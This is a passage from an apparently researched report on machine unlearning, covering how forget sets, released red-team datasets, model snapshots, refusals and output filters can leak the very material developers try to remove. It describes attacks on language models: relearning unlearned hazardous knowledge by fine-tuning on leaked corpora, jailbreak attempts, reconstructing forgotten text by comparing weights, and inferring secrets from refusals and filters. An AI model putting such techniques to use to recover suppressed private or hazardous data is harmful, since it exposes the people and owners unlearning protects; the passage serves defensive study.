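Here ℓ is the average negative log probability of the tokens to suppress. If g is their geometric mean probability, the strength of the push on ℓ is 2g²/(1 + g²). For a window to which the model gives a high probability, with g = 0.9, this is about 0.90. If half the tokens in a window from the sandwich review are lyrics with a probability of 0.9 and the other half are the critic's own words with a probability of 0.1, g is 0.3 and the push is only about 0.17. Including the critic's words therefore weakens the push to suppress the lyrics.

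UNDIAL applies the same adjustment to each token, regardless of the surrounding text. It subtracts 10 from the token's raw score, which divides the token's odds by about 22,000. A token with a probability of 0.9 therefore gets a target probability of about 0.0004.

RMU's average reduction of 32.8% comes almost entirely from Llama. The forget set cut Llama's requested windows by 97% and left the other two models' almost unchanged. It also removed most of Llama's general ability, and the model's score on school mathematics problems dropped from 51% to about 2%.

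### A forget set that contains the whole song

With every method in these experiments, the most effective forget set was the protected text itself. This set consists of overlapping 200-character windows, each starting ten characters after the previous one. Except near the beginning and end of a work, every character therefore appears in 20 windows, ten times in the prompt and ten times in the text to suppress. Llama's forget set had 8,513 windows, or about 1.7 million characters, made from roughly 95,000 characters of original text.

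Anyone who obtains such a file can reassemble the songs, because neighbouring windows share 190 characters. One window in twenty is enough if the chosen windows lie end to end. Even if the developer deleted 95% of the windows at random, a given character would disappear only if all 20 windows containing it were deleted. The probability of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so nearly two-thirds of the text would remain.

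The file also contains far more text than anyone could readily extract from the model. Before unlearning, only 599 of Llama's 8,513 windows were extractable. The model would have printed each of the other 93% less than once in a thousand attempts, if ever.

A stolen file of this kind reveals little if it contains hit songs or public-domain books, since those texts are already on the web. The developer's problem is that it made and kept another copy of a work after the owner complained about copying. Theft would be more serious if the file contained an unpublished manuscript or private letters, and the forget set might be the easiest place to steal them. Some output checks could use hashes, which are fingerprints of a text, instead of the words, but an unlearning loss needs the words themselves.

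A search-based forget set isn't necessarily safer than the lyrics alone, because it probably includes pages with the complete lyrics and adds other people's articles and forum posts. With UNDIAL, though, the BM25 set came within two percentage points of the lyrics set on requested works with about a third as many windows, which suggests that a developer may not need to store every overlapping window.

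### What would change in a blind search

All these experiments start from a named work and a complete reference text. In blind red-teaming, a developer has neither, so they can't calculate the probability of the correct continuation. They can only sample outputs and then work out which are copies. A passage whose probability just reaches the threshold of 0.001 would take about 3,000 attempts with the right prompt for a 95% chance of appearing at least once. In CleanSlate, a single pass through the model is enough to show that the same passage meets the threshold.

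The developer would also have to recognise a copy. DeepMind's team could compare Gopher's replies with its training text, but a developer without that text might mistake a common phrase for a memorised one, or miss a lyric in which the model changed a word. Random prompts would mostly miss the cases that matter to individual owners. The low average for Books3 shows that a search could easily find almost nothing even when the model can recite all of *1984*.

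A set mined this way would therefore consist mainly of choruses and famous lines, and would contain less of each work than CleanSlate's test passages. It might still be enough, since Yao and colleagues suppressed passages of a Harry Potter novel that were not in their forget set, but CleanSlate did not test whether a smaller set works. Unlike a plain copy of the lyrics, the mined set would also show which lines the model reproduces and which prompts produce them.

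Developers who recognise a leaked line would probably next look up the title, fetch the full text and cut it into windows, which would expand the record from a few lines to a complete copy. They could instead have the model write the forget set, as an earlier benchmark called RWKU does.

### Using automated attacks to find collateral damage

CleanSlate measures collateral suppression with fixed tests. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used automated red-teaming to look for damage that such tests miss. They searched for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards.

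They began with questions close to the removed material. A language model picked keywords from the forget set and wrote ordinary questions around them. For example, a text on making a bomb by mixing two substances might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. To search more widely, they trained a question-writing model with reinforcement learning, much as the DeepMind team had done with Gopher. The DeepMind team had rewarded questions that drew offensive replies, while they rewarded variety and valid questions that drew nonsense. A filter then removed invalid questions and any that could be answered from the forget set.

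A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the share that scored 1, which usually means the answer was gibberish or a fragment. MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Unlearning method | Questions near the removed material | Questions from the trained search | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' full method | 38.5% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.2% |
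| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 31.7% | 82.3% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |

The original models scored 1 on at most 1% of the questions in any group. After RMU removed hazardous biology, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine or molecular biology, although its MMLU score had barely changed.

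The 98.7% refers to 74 of 75 questions that the search had kept because the edited model failed on them, so it mainly confirms that the failures were repeatable. It is not a failure rate for everyday questions. The 75.2% is better evidence of how far the damage spreads, because a language model wrote those 161 questions without any feedback from the edited model, though they cover only topics close to the forget set.

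These failures were not easy to fix, even once they had been found. When Ko and colleagues trained one edited model to match the original model's answers to the questions they had found, it answered nearby questions well again, but its rate of harmful replies rose from zero to 90%. Ordinary training on good answers raised the rate from zero to 10%. The team also tried adding the questions to the retain set, repeating the unlearning and searching again. Harmful replies stayed at zero through three rounds, but each new search found another group of questions, and the model failed 87% to 95% of them.

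*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) cites three recent benchmarks in which standard methods still struggled to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related, harmless knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict this damage before any training, using features of the forget set and of the knowledge at risk. That could spare developers some failed attempts, each of which leaves a damaged snapshot of the model to store or delete.

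In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), negative preference optimisation sharply reduced word-for-word copying from copyrighted books, but some similarity in style and fictional setting remained. The method also steered models away from quotation, which European law can allow when the quotation is proportionate and names its source.

A list of knowledge holes is also sensitive, even though every question on it is harmless. The nearby questions come directly from keywords in the forget set, and the RMU questions from the trained search were similar in meaning to them. Someone who saw only the questions the edited model failed could make a good guess at the subject the developer tried to remove.

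## Releasing red-team records: attack transcripts, hazardous-knowledge corpora and hashed books

The records described so far would mostly get out by theft or accident, but researchers also publish some of them on purpose. Anthropic published whole red-team conversations in 2022. Two years later, the WMDP benchmark published its test questions but restricted some of the texts used for unlearning. HarmBench published hashes of copyrighted works instead of the works themselves.

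### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to try to provoke its models into harmful replies in open-ended conversations. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes the work, and the company released a file of 38,961 attacks in August 2022. The models had between 2.7 billion and 52 billion parameters and ranged from a plain language model to one trained with RLHF to be harmless. As far as the team knew, nobody else had released attacks on a model trained with RLHF for safety.

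Each record contains the conversation, the model's type and size, and the worker's short description of the attack plan. It also contains two measures of success: the worker's own rating from 0 to 4, and a score from a model trained to recognise harmful replies. Anyone who downloads the file can sort it by either measure and start with the attacks that worked best.

The file also holds information about the attackers. Each worker's conversations are labeled with the same arbitrary number, and about 50 people wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, or around 600 each. Ganguli and colleagues state that the file identifies nobody, and they had warned workers not to type in personal details. Still, several hundred conversations by the same person could reveal who that person is.

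Some workers tried to get addresses, phone numbers or passport numbers out of the models. The team searched for such details with a regular expression, a pattern that describes the format of a string. They checked a sample of the matches by hand and removed every conversation that matched. The models made up some of these details. In one example in the paper, the team blacked out a name and address even though the address didn't exist.

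Anthropic warns that some personal details may remain in the transcripts. It also published the pattern it used to filter them, which shows what the filter could miss. The phone number part matches only numbers with an area code, so it would have missed Marta Ellison's 555-0142. Anthropic also kept the unfiltered data, just as DeepMind's team needed an unmasked copy of the phone numbers from Gopher.

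Ganguli and colleagues gave reasons for and against releasing their red-team attacks. Other researchers could use the attacks to build classifiers and automated red-teaming, and few could afford to collect their own. Paying the workers cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. But someone could also train a harmful model on the data or use it to find weaknesses in deployed systems. Readers might find the text upsetting, and critics could quote the worst replies to embarrass the company.

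Ganguli and colleagues had in mind a recent example of misuse, GPT-4chan, which an independent researcher had trained on hateful forum posts in June 2022. The example supports both sides of the argument over release, because it shows that people will train harmful models on public data but don't need Anthropic's file to do it. The academics and company representatives the team consulted generally favoured release. The team still regretted having to decide "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions.

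When Anthropic released the data, it asked people not to train more harmful models on it. Taken literally, that would rule out SKU, which trains a harmful model to subtract it. Anthropic also planned no updates or deletions, although people could write to the company to request them.

### WMDP's public questions and restricted corpora

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model has knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The questions cost more than $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 of them, while the conference version by Li and colleagues has 3,668.

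The team wanted questions that would detect dangerous knowledge without teaching it, so the writers asked about knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or is one component of it. The team dropped questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped the team check the set against US export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which the team kept as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is encouraging for anyone deciding what to publish, because scores on the milder public questions were a good indication of the models' more dangerous knowledge. However, outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the 122 private questions.

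Questions are enough to measure knowledge, but the unlearning method also needs text to train against. For biology, this forget corpus consists of the research papers that the question writers had used, all from the public database PubMed. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed, usable instructions on attacking computers. They kept only passages that scored at least 9, which were the most dangerous ones, even though the experts had removed the most dangerous questions.

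The biosecurity organisation SecureBio shares the biology corpus on request. In November 2025, applicants had to enter their names, affiliations and collaborators in an online form and agree not to pass the papers to anyone else without permission. The vetting was probably light, because applicants without an institution could enter "N/A" and those who had received nothing after 24 hours were told to send an email. But the form gives SecureBio a list of who has the corpus.

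In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's download page, *WMDP Benchmark*, still listed the questions, the biology corpus with about 24,500 entries and the cybersecurity corpus with about 1,000. *SHRED* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, describes both corpora as "release-controlled". Li and colleagues, who made WMDP, did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model's other abilities, and they released no forget corpus for it. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) left the chemistry questions out of its tests because there was no such corpus.

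### HarmBench and the use of hashes

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test for comparing red-teaming methods. It has 510 harmful tasks, 100 of which ask the model for copyrighted text. For the other tasks, a judge model decides whether the target model tried to comply. That doesn't work well for copyright, because a passage inspired by a book can look much like a failed attempt to copy it. The target therefore fails the test on copyright tasks only if it produces the actual text. To check this without sharing the works, the team released only their hashes.

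A hash function turns a piece of data into a code, and the same data always gives the same code. A toy version for phone numbers could multiply the number by 7,919 and keep the last four digits, which turns Ellison's 555-0142 into 4498. A tester who holds only this code can apply the same rule to every number a model prints. The number 555-0143 gives 2417, which doesn't match. If the model prints 555-0142, the codes match, and the tester learns of the leak without having needed a readable copy of the number.

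The toy code is too short for real use, because 1,000 seven-digit numbers share the code 4498. Real hashes are usually long enough to make accidental matches very unlikely, but they change completely when one letter of the text changes. This is a problem for a copyright test, since a model may get a word wrong. HarmBench therefore cuts each work into overlapping chunks and compares them using MinHash, a technique for finding similar texts.

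Take the sentences "Marta repairs bicycles after dark" and "Marta fixes bicycles after dark". Each contains four pairs of neighbouring words. If A and B are the two sets of pairs, they have two pairs in common and six different pairs between them, so their overlap is:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 2/6

MinHash uses a hash function to assign a number to every pair and keeps only the smallest number from each sentence. The two numbers match if the pair with the lowest number of all six appears in both sentences, which happens with probability 2/6. Over many different hash functions, the share of matches approaches one third. The tester can then set a threshold for how much overlap counts as a copy.

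The hashes are still easy to obtain. In April 2026, a Hugging Face page with a copy of the files, *HarmBench Copyright Classifier Hashes*, showed 898 downloads in the previous month.

### What hashes can't do

A hash can confirm a copy only after the model has produced it. HarmBench has the model pick the most likely token at every step and checks the first 512 tokens, so it would usually miss a passage that the model reproduces once in a hundred attempts. CleanSlate's calculation would detect that passage, but it requires the original text.

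Unlearning also requires the book's text, because a developer can't tell from a hash which tokens to make less likely. The developer therefore generally needs the book, though an outside tester can work without it.

Hashes also give little protection to short items. There are only ten million seven-digit phone numbers, and a computer that tries a million per second can hash all of them in ten seconds. A billion possible Social Security numbers would take about 17 minutes. A longer hash doesn't help Ellison, because only her number would match it. The toy code matches 1,000 numbers, but someone who knows that local numbers begin with 555 can still pick out hers. Mixing a secret key into the hash would stop outsiders from checking their guesses, but every tester would need the key.

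Mazeika and colleagues call their hashes irreversible, which is reasonable for long passages because nobody can try every possible page of prose. *Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) presents a way to share whole copyrighted corpora as hashes and lets the creator choose the hash length, which affects how easily the hashes can be attacked. The paper concludes that reconstruction is impractical unless the user already has a very similar copy of the text. This protects a novel from people who don't own it, but not a list of phone numbers, because an attacker can try every possible number.

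| Release | Published | Held back | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks | Conversations, ratings and scores | Conversations with apparent personal data, and the scoring model | Public since August 2022 |
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions | 122 biology questions and any chemistry forget corpus | Biology corpus on request in November 2025; questions and two forget corpora listed in June 2026 |
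| HarmBench | Harmful tasks and hashes | Copyrighted text | Copy of the hashes online in April 2026 |

### Whether a collection adds to what is already public

A sceptic could argue that none of these precautions matter much. The biology papers are on PubMed, the hacking instructions are on GitHub, and anyone with access to a model can attack it to try to extract material it already contains. On this view, gathering the material in one file may add very little risk.

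HarmBench includes a small test of this objection. One of its developers took 20 tasks at random from each of three collections and tried to accomplish them with Google. The searches succeeded for 50% of the tasks from AdvBench and 55% of those from MaliciousInstruct, two older collections, so the sceptic is right that a search engine would have been enough for around half of the older tasks. The searches succeeded for none of HarmBench's contextual tasks, which come with detailed background material, such as a profile of the person to be deceived. The sample is too small to rule out that some contextual tasks are searchable. If 14% of them were, a sample of 20 would still contain no searchable tasks about one time in 20.

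Even when every item is public, though, finding them takes work. The roughly 1,000 entries in WMDP's cybersecurity corpus were selected through a wide search and a strict filter. A thief would get these entries without having to run the search or judge the passages.

The labels in Anthropic's file save work in a different way. Many of the 38,961 attacks failed, and the ratings separate these from the ones that succeeded. They also confirm that a prompt worked on a particular type and size of model, which nobody can tell from the prompt alone. Each attack cost about $1.50 in wages, or at least $15 with engineering and computing included. This expense was one of the team's reasons for releasing the file. The file can save an attacker the same work and money it saves a safety researcher, although an attacker may need only a few prompts that work.

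The objection is weakest for rare private details. Gopher printed 72 phone numbers that occurred only once in its training text. They were "public" only in the sense that they existed somewhere in an enormous corpus, and a list of them would be far more useful to a scammer than the corpus.

The objection is strongest for chart songs, well-known jailbreaks and attacks on models that nobody uses any more. Anthropic's file is probably of little direct use for attacking the models of 2026, because the workers wrote their attacks by hand for much weaker ones. The harmful replies in the file could still serve as training data, but so could those in other public collections.

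### Using a leaked forget set to undo unlearning

A leaked list of phone numbers is harmful whether or not the model has forgotten them. Leaked hazardous knowledge might do less harm after unlearning, because the model can no longer explain or extend the stolen text, but the text can also help someone reverse the unlearning.

Li and colleagues tested an unlearning method called CUT, though the conference version of their paper uses RMU. CUT compares a model's internal signals after "You are a novice" and "You are an expert" in some hazardous subject. It then trains the model to shift its signals for the forget corpus in the direction from expert to novice. On Zephyr, a model with 7 billion weights, this lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. Guessing gives 25% on both. General knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. In the same tests,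 Yao and colleagues' method left the biology score at 59.5% and lowered general knowledge to 45.2%.

The team also tried an automated jailbreak on a larger model. The attack found working prompts for the original version within 50 steps but none for the edited version after 2,500, though the team tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

Further training was much more effective. After applying CUT to Mistral 7B, the team fine-tuned the model on a cybersecurity corpus, and its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. According to the paper's main text, this was the retain corpus, which covers harmless topics such as databases and operating systems, but according to the graph's caption it was the forget set. A leaked forget set would be enough to undo the unlearning if the caption is right, and an attacker wouldn't even need one if the main text is right. Either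 way, the result is hard to reconcile with the Center for AI Safety's claim, in its summary *The WMDP Benchmark*, that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

Even a partial leak is a concern, because an attacker who trains an unlearned model on part of the forget set might also restore its knowledge of the rest. Barez and colleagues cite six papers in which models relearned unlearned knowledge from a small number of examples.

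To see how that could happen, suppose a model prints a phone number with probability g × m, where g is the same for all phone numbers and m measures how firmly the model has memorised a particular one. Before unlearning, g is 0.96 and m for Ellison's number is 0.5, so the probability is 0.48. Unlearning lowers g to 0.02 but leaves m unchanged, which reduces the probability to 0.01.

Then a few other people's numbers leak from the forget set, and someone fine-tunes the model on them. If this raises g to 0.9, the probability of Ellison's number rises to 0.45, even though hers did not leak. If unlearning had reduced m to zero, training on the other numbers would not have brought hers back. How much a leaked fragment can restore therefore depends on whether the update removed the material or only suppressed it. In the very small networks that Kodama and colleagues studied, erased concepts often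 came back after training on other concepts, so the update had only suppressed them.

People who can't fine-tune the model can put leaked text into a prompt. If the model still reads and reasons well after unlearning, it may be able to summarise the text, translate it or answer questions about it, because it doesn't have to recall the text from its weights. A method like CUT, which distorts the model's signals when hazardous text appears, could interfere with this. It would then interfere just as much when a virologist pasted in a paper for a legitimate reason.

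Li and colleagues designed CUT for hosted models, whose owners can respond to fine-tuning. They suggest that a company could let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning again before deploying it. The company would have to keep the forget corpus for as long as it offered fine-tuning. Nobody can enforce a second round of unlearning on a model with downloadable weights, so a leak of the corpus is harder to contain.

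### What researchers gain from access

Outside researchers needed the WMDP corpora to discover that a substantial share of the benchmark's questions depend on knowledge the forget corpus doesn't contain. *SHRED* searched the forget corpus for the longer words in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences.

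A method that removed only the cybersecurity corpus should therefore leave a model able to answer many of the benchmark's questions. If the score falls to guessing level, the method has suppressed other knowledge as well. The developer may have wanted that, but it could also explain some of the collateral suppression seen after CUT, when Zephyr's score on a general virology test fell from 52.4% to 22.9% and its score on computer security fell from 63% to 50%.

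Checks like this don't require making the corpus public. SecureBio's form gives researchers access to the biology papers while limiting who may pass them on. Researchers can still break the agreement, and a leaked copy is as hard to recall as a public one, but fewer people hold copies.

Keeping some material private can make a test better. HarmBench has 100 tasks for development and 410 for the final test, and developers must promise not to tune their models on the final 410. All 510 are public, so the rule depends on developers' honesty. Developers can't tune their models on WMDP's 122 private questions because they can't see them. An independent organisation could hold such a set and run it on other people's models, which would also let someone other than the benchmark's creators confirm the results.

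The case for publishing personal data is much weaker. Other researchers can test an unlearning method without Ellison's real number by training a model on invented ones and repeating the experiment. An auditor checking a claim about a particular company's model may need the real list, but can examine it on the company's own computers. The company can then publish its search code and the number of leaks before and after unlearning, without the phone numbers or the prompts that produced them.

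## What the edited model reveals: saved copies, refusals and output filters

Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn Marta Ellison's phone number, then deletes the attack log, the forget set and the retest set. The developer still has the edited model, probably a snapshot of the old one, and perhaps an output filter. Researchers have recovered forgotten passages from pairs of old and edited models, forgotten questions from refusals, and blocked text from filters, even though none of these contains a readable list of the forgotten items.

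### What changes between two snapshots

*TRACE* (2026) describes a method that reconstructs text in the forget set from the model's weights before and after unlearning, without any hint about what the text said. It uses changes in the model's embeddings and likelihoods. Subtracting one set of weights from the other can already produce a model that readily gives the unwanted output, but an outsider then has to know what to ask it.

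A language model keeps its token embeddings in a table, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Many models use a row only when its token appears in the input, so an update changes only the rows for tokens in the training examples. If a row differs between the two snapshots, the unlearning data contained that token. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and eight short passages might use 300 of them. Knowing which 300 cuts the number of choices for each token by a factor of about 100, and the number of possible ten-token phrases by a factor of about 10²⁰.

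Unlearning also makes the forgotten text less likely. If each digit of Ellison's number has a probability of 0.9 before the update and 0.05 after it, the perplexity of the number rises from 1.1 to 20. An ordinary sentence might go from 8 to 9, and a random string of words has a high perplexity in both models. Text whose perplexity goes from low to high therefore probably comes from the forget set.

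### How much text came back

The team fine-tuned five open models on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and then had each one unlearn eight question-and-answer pairs at a time. The table gives the share of pairs that the method recovered exactly, as a range across six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO). For the middle column, the search used the changed embeddings to narrow down the words but judged the candidates using only the old model.

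| Model | Without comparing likelihoods | With both kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 10–34% | 93–96% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8–29% | 90–96% |
| Mistral 7B | 38–48% | 61–93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 65–71% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 3–10% | 68–79% |

Gentler unlearning did not prevent recovery. On Llama 2 7B, the method recovered 95% of the pairs after gradient ascent and 94% after NPO. Qwen2.5 3B uses the same table for reading tokens and predicting them, so an update changes every row a little. The rows for the forgotten tokens still tended to change most, and the team worked with the 6,000 largest changes.

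A reconstruction counted as exact if it contained all the words of the original in the right order, even with extra words in between. The score measures how many of the forgotten passages were recovered, not how many of the reconstructions were genuine. An outsider would probably get some false reconstructions too and would have to guess which were genuine.

The results were similar for sentences from real news articles. With Llama 2 7B, the method recovered 93% to 96% of them. The team replaced people's names with a placeholder in the published examples. Another test used biomedical texts from the WMDP benchmark, but these came from its harmless retain corpus, so nobody has used this method to recover the hazardous material.

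All these results depend on favourable conditions. The team had trained each model on the text five times shortly before unlearning it, so the models had learned it well. With TinyLlama and the news sentences, exact recovery was 51% after four training passes, 76% after five and 84% after six. Larger forget sets also made recovery harder. On Llama 2 7B and TOFU, recovery fell from 95% with eight pairs to 71% with 128, though in another test a wider search made up for most of the loss.

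The method works best with both sets of weights, but it can also work from each version's next-token probabilities. Without the embeddings, recovery on TinyLlama after five training passes fell from 76% to 55%. A company that lets customers query both versions and see token probabilities could therefore leak forgotten text without releasing any weights.

### Why retraining can leak too

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, found that even retraining a model without the unwanted data does not prevent leaks if somebody has the old model. The problem therefore does not lie only in the way unlearning changes the weights.

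A model retrained without Ellison's page reveals nothing about it by itself. But the old model's predictions reflect both her page and the rest of the training text, while the retrained model's reflect only the rest, so comparing them can reveal her page's influence. Suppose the true next digit is 5, and the old model gives 5 a probability of 0.3 and 7 a probability of 0.5. Anyone who asked it for the number would usually get a 7. The retrained model gives 5 a probability of 0.05 and 7 a probability of 0.55. The 7 is about as likely as before, so it must come from a common pattern. Only the 5 has lost most of its probability, which suggests that it came from the missing page.

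Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several datasets, then repeated the fine-tuning with a tenth of the data left out. They assumed the attacker already knew the opening of each forgotten passage, usually its first half. The table shows how often the attacker recovered the rest word for word.

| Forgotten data | Model | Retrained model alone | Old model alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
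| News | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| News | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented authors | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented authors | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Biomedical papers | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| Biomedical papers | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

A separate test used 1,000 patient records generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro and an attacker who might know a patient's name, date of birth or date of visit. The attacker recovered 14% of the records exactly using the old model alone, and 21% using the two models together.

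Wu and colleagues conclude that unlearning can increase the leakage it should prevent. This is true for an attacker who already has the old model, but the increase is between 2.5 and 12.3 percentage points, and most of the leak often comes from the old model. Retraining nearly eliminates the leak for anyone without the old model. It is also much safer than a quick update such as NPO when the attacker has no hint of the text. In a comparison in *TRACE*, exact recovery was 51% after NPO and 5% after retraining.

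*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a broader comparison of 21 published attacks and defences under common conditions. One test measured how well an attacker could tell which training pictures a developer had removed from an image classifier by retraining it. With only the old model, the guesses were right 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. With both the old and retrained models, the best attack was right 93.7% of the time. Removing a random tenth of the pictures also made many of the remaining ones easier to identify as training data.

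### Defences that blur the difference

A developer could try to make the two versions harder to compare, for instance by adding noise to the updates. In *TRACE*, the strongest noise lowered the similarity between the recovered and original text from 0.88 to 0.41, but it also weakened the unlearning. When Wu and colleagues added enough noise during retraining, the leak fell to about what the old model leaked on its own, but the new model was hardly better at its task than before any fine-tuning.

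Small updates don't hide much either. When the reconstruction method's developers set 99% of each update to zero, the similarity was still 0.82, although the model had hardly unlearned anything. Rounding the edited weights to four bits left exact recovery at 95%. Deleting half of the edited model's weights lowered the similarity from 0.96 to 0.64, but it also made the model assign a much higher probability to the forgotten text again.

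Mixing the unlearning with other changes seems more natural, since companies often release several improvements together. Further training on up to 500 retained examples made reconstruction harder but did not stop it. Wu and colleagues added ten times as much unrelated text as they had removed, which more than doubled the cost of retraining but reduced the leak only slightly. A large update with months of new data might hide more, but these experiments give little reason to rely on it.

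Qian and colleagues tested a defence against this kind of comparison that limits how much the model's internal signals reveal about the forgotten data. They judged that it and the other existing defences had limited effect. Until better defences exist, the main protection is to keep people from getting both versions of the model.

### Why developers keep the old model

Developers have good reasons to keep the old weights for a while. Some unlearning methods need them during the update, and afterwards the old model is a useful fallback. Ko and colleagues found that unlearning can damage abilities that standard tests miss, and a developer who discovers the damage later will want to restore the earlier version.

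Auditors may also ask for both versions to check that the leak has stopped. The developer could run the agreed tests, record the number of leaks and delete the old weights, but an auditor who later thought of a new test could not run it on both versions. Keeping the old weights allows later comparisons, but it also keeps the means to reconstruct the forgotten text. One compromise is to let the auditor test the old model without copying it, and to set a date for deleting it.

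Companies sometimes release a new version gradually, so some customers use the old model while others use the new one. During that time, anyone with access to both can compare the two models' answers. Hiding token probabilities makes this harder, though someone could estimate them by asking the same question many times.

In federated learning, many organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, and each receives every new version. If one hospital asks for a patient's record to be unlearned and the next version contains no other change, every other participant has copies of the model from just before and just after the unlearning. *TRACE* describes this risk but does not test it.

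Withdrawing the old model does not protect against people who copied it or saved its answers. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who tried to extract private text from a hosted model might have kept its probabilities and could later compare them with the new version's. Deleting the old weights may also achieve little if the developer keeps the gradients from the update, since other researchers have reconstructed text from gradients.

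The riskiest release is a small privacy patch that makes no other changes to an open-weight model. Anyone can download both versions, and people who want the private text will know from the announcement that comparing them can help find it. The developer may still be right to publish the patch, because most users will replace the old model and stop exposing the text to people who ask for it.

### When the refused question is the secret

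Refusals can leak information even if an attacker has no old model or probabilities to compare. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* describes a clinical assistant that has unlearned a link between a patient and HIV treatment or psychiatric care. Suppose the assistant answers other questions about Ellison normally but refuses in an unusual way when asked which clinic handles her HIV treatment. The refusal suggests that she has HIV, even though it doesn't name a clinic. Similarly, a legal assistant that refuses questions about Company A buying Company B can reveal a planned takeover.

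Most tests of unlearning start with the forgotten questions and check whether the model still answers them. In the clinical example, the researchers tested whether an outsider could discover the questions. Their simulated outsider could send prompts and read the replies but had no access to the weights, the token probabilities or the forget set. The outsider also had a collection of questions about things the model had not unlearned, which supplied names and typical wordings.

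The experiments used three synthetic benchmarks, three models and three unlearning methods that lead the model to refuse. Each question in PISTOL is about a relation between two parties, while each question in DUSK and TOFU is about one person or thing. The table gives averages for cases where the model had unlearned questions about a single target.

| Benchmark | Target identified | Forgotten questions recovered | Share of reconstructed questions that were right | Prompts used, out of all combinations |
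|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 100% | 86% | 68% | 500 of 1,278 |
| PISTOL | 100% | 95% | 66% | 1,000 of 18,216 |
| TOFU | 100% | 87% | 58% | 5,000 of 804,138 |

A third or more of the reconstructed questions were wrong. A language model counted a question as right if it had the same topic as the original, even if the wording differed. For the clinical assistant, the topic would be enough to do harm. When the model had unlearned two people, both always topped the list of suspects, but the outsider couldn't always tell that there were two. In one set of nine runs on TOFU, the method got the number right only four times.

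Models that scored well on forgetting still leaked the forgotten questions. After NPO on PISTOL, the models' replies had no words in common with the forgotten answers, yet the researchers recovered 96% of the questions. With LUNAR, a method that steers the model towards its usual response to things it doesn't know, they recovered fewer questions (78% on average), but a larger share of their reconstructions were right.

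Making the model refuse more widely may not hide the target. In PISTOL, the models accidentally refused questions about neighbouring pairs too. Because of these extra refusals, a simple search that tried every combination named the right pair in only 89% of runs, but the more selective search still named it every time. Refusing even more widely would make the model less useful and would still leave a boundary between the questions it answers and those it refuses.

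That edge can be uneven for real facts too. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) trained a model to say "No idea" about certain historical topics and asked it 4,000 questions about related ones. The model failed to answer 4.2% of them properly, ranging from 0.5% for questions about space missions to 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. These rates are low, and most questions never led to a refusal in any wording, but someone who asked enough questions would find more refusals near some topics than others.

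Varying the wording of refusals probably won't help much, because the search uses their meaning as well as their words and combines evidence from many replies. The researchers would like a model to respond to questions about forgotten material in a way that nobody can distinguish from its ordinary behaviour. For the clinical assistant, that could mean giving the same reply to any question about a patient's HIV treatment, whether or not the patient has HIV. A hospital could adopt such a rule for a few sensitive subjects, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for an arbitrary forget set without making the model much less useful.

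The attack can also test only names the attacker already has, and here those names came from questions the model still answers. A hospital's patients or a company's customers are easy to list, but an outsider would have no reason to ask about Ellison if she appears only on one old web page.

### Filters that confirm what they block

Instead of editing the model, a developer can block unwanted text in its output. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a filter can reveal what it blocks. If a chatbot will repeat 555-0143 on request but not 555-0142, this confirms that 555-0142 is Ellison's number.

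The team tried this on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that can block output resembling its training data. They took pieces of code added to a popular project over several years and checked which ones Copilot would print with the filter on. It printed every piece added after October 2021, so its training data probably ended then. The date was harmless, but the test worked on a commercial product whose filter the team had never seen.

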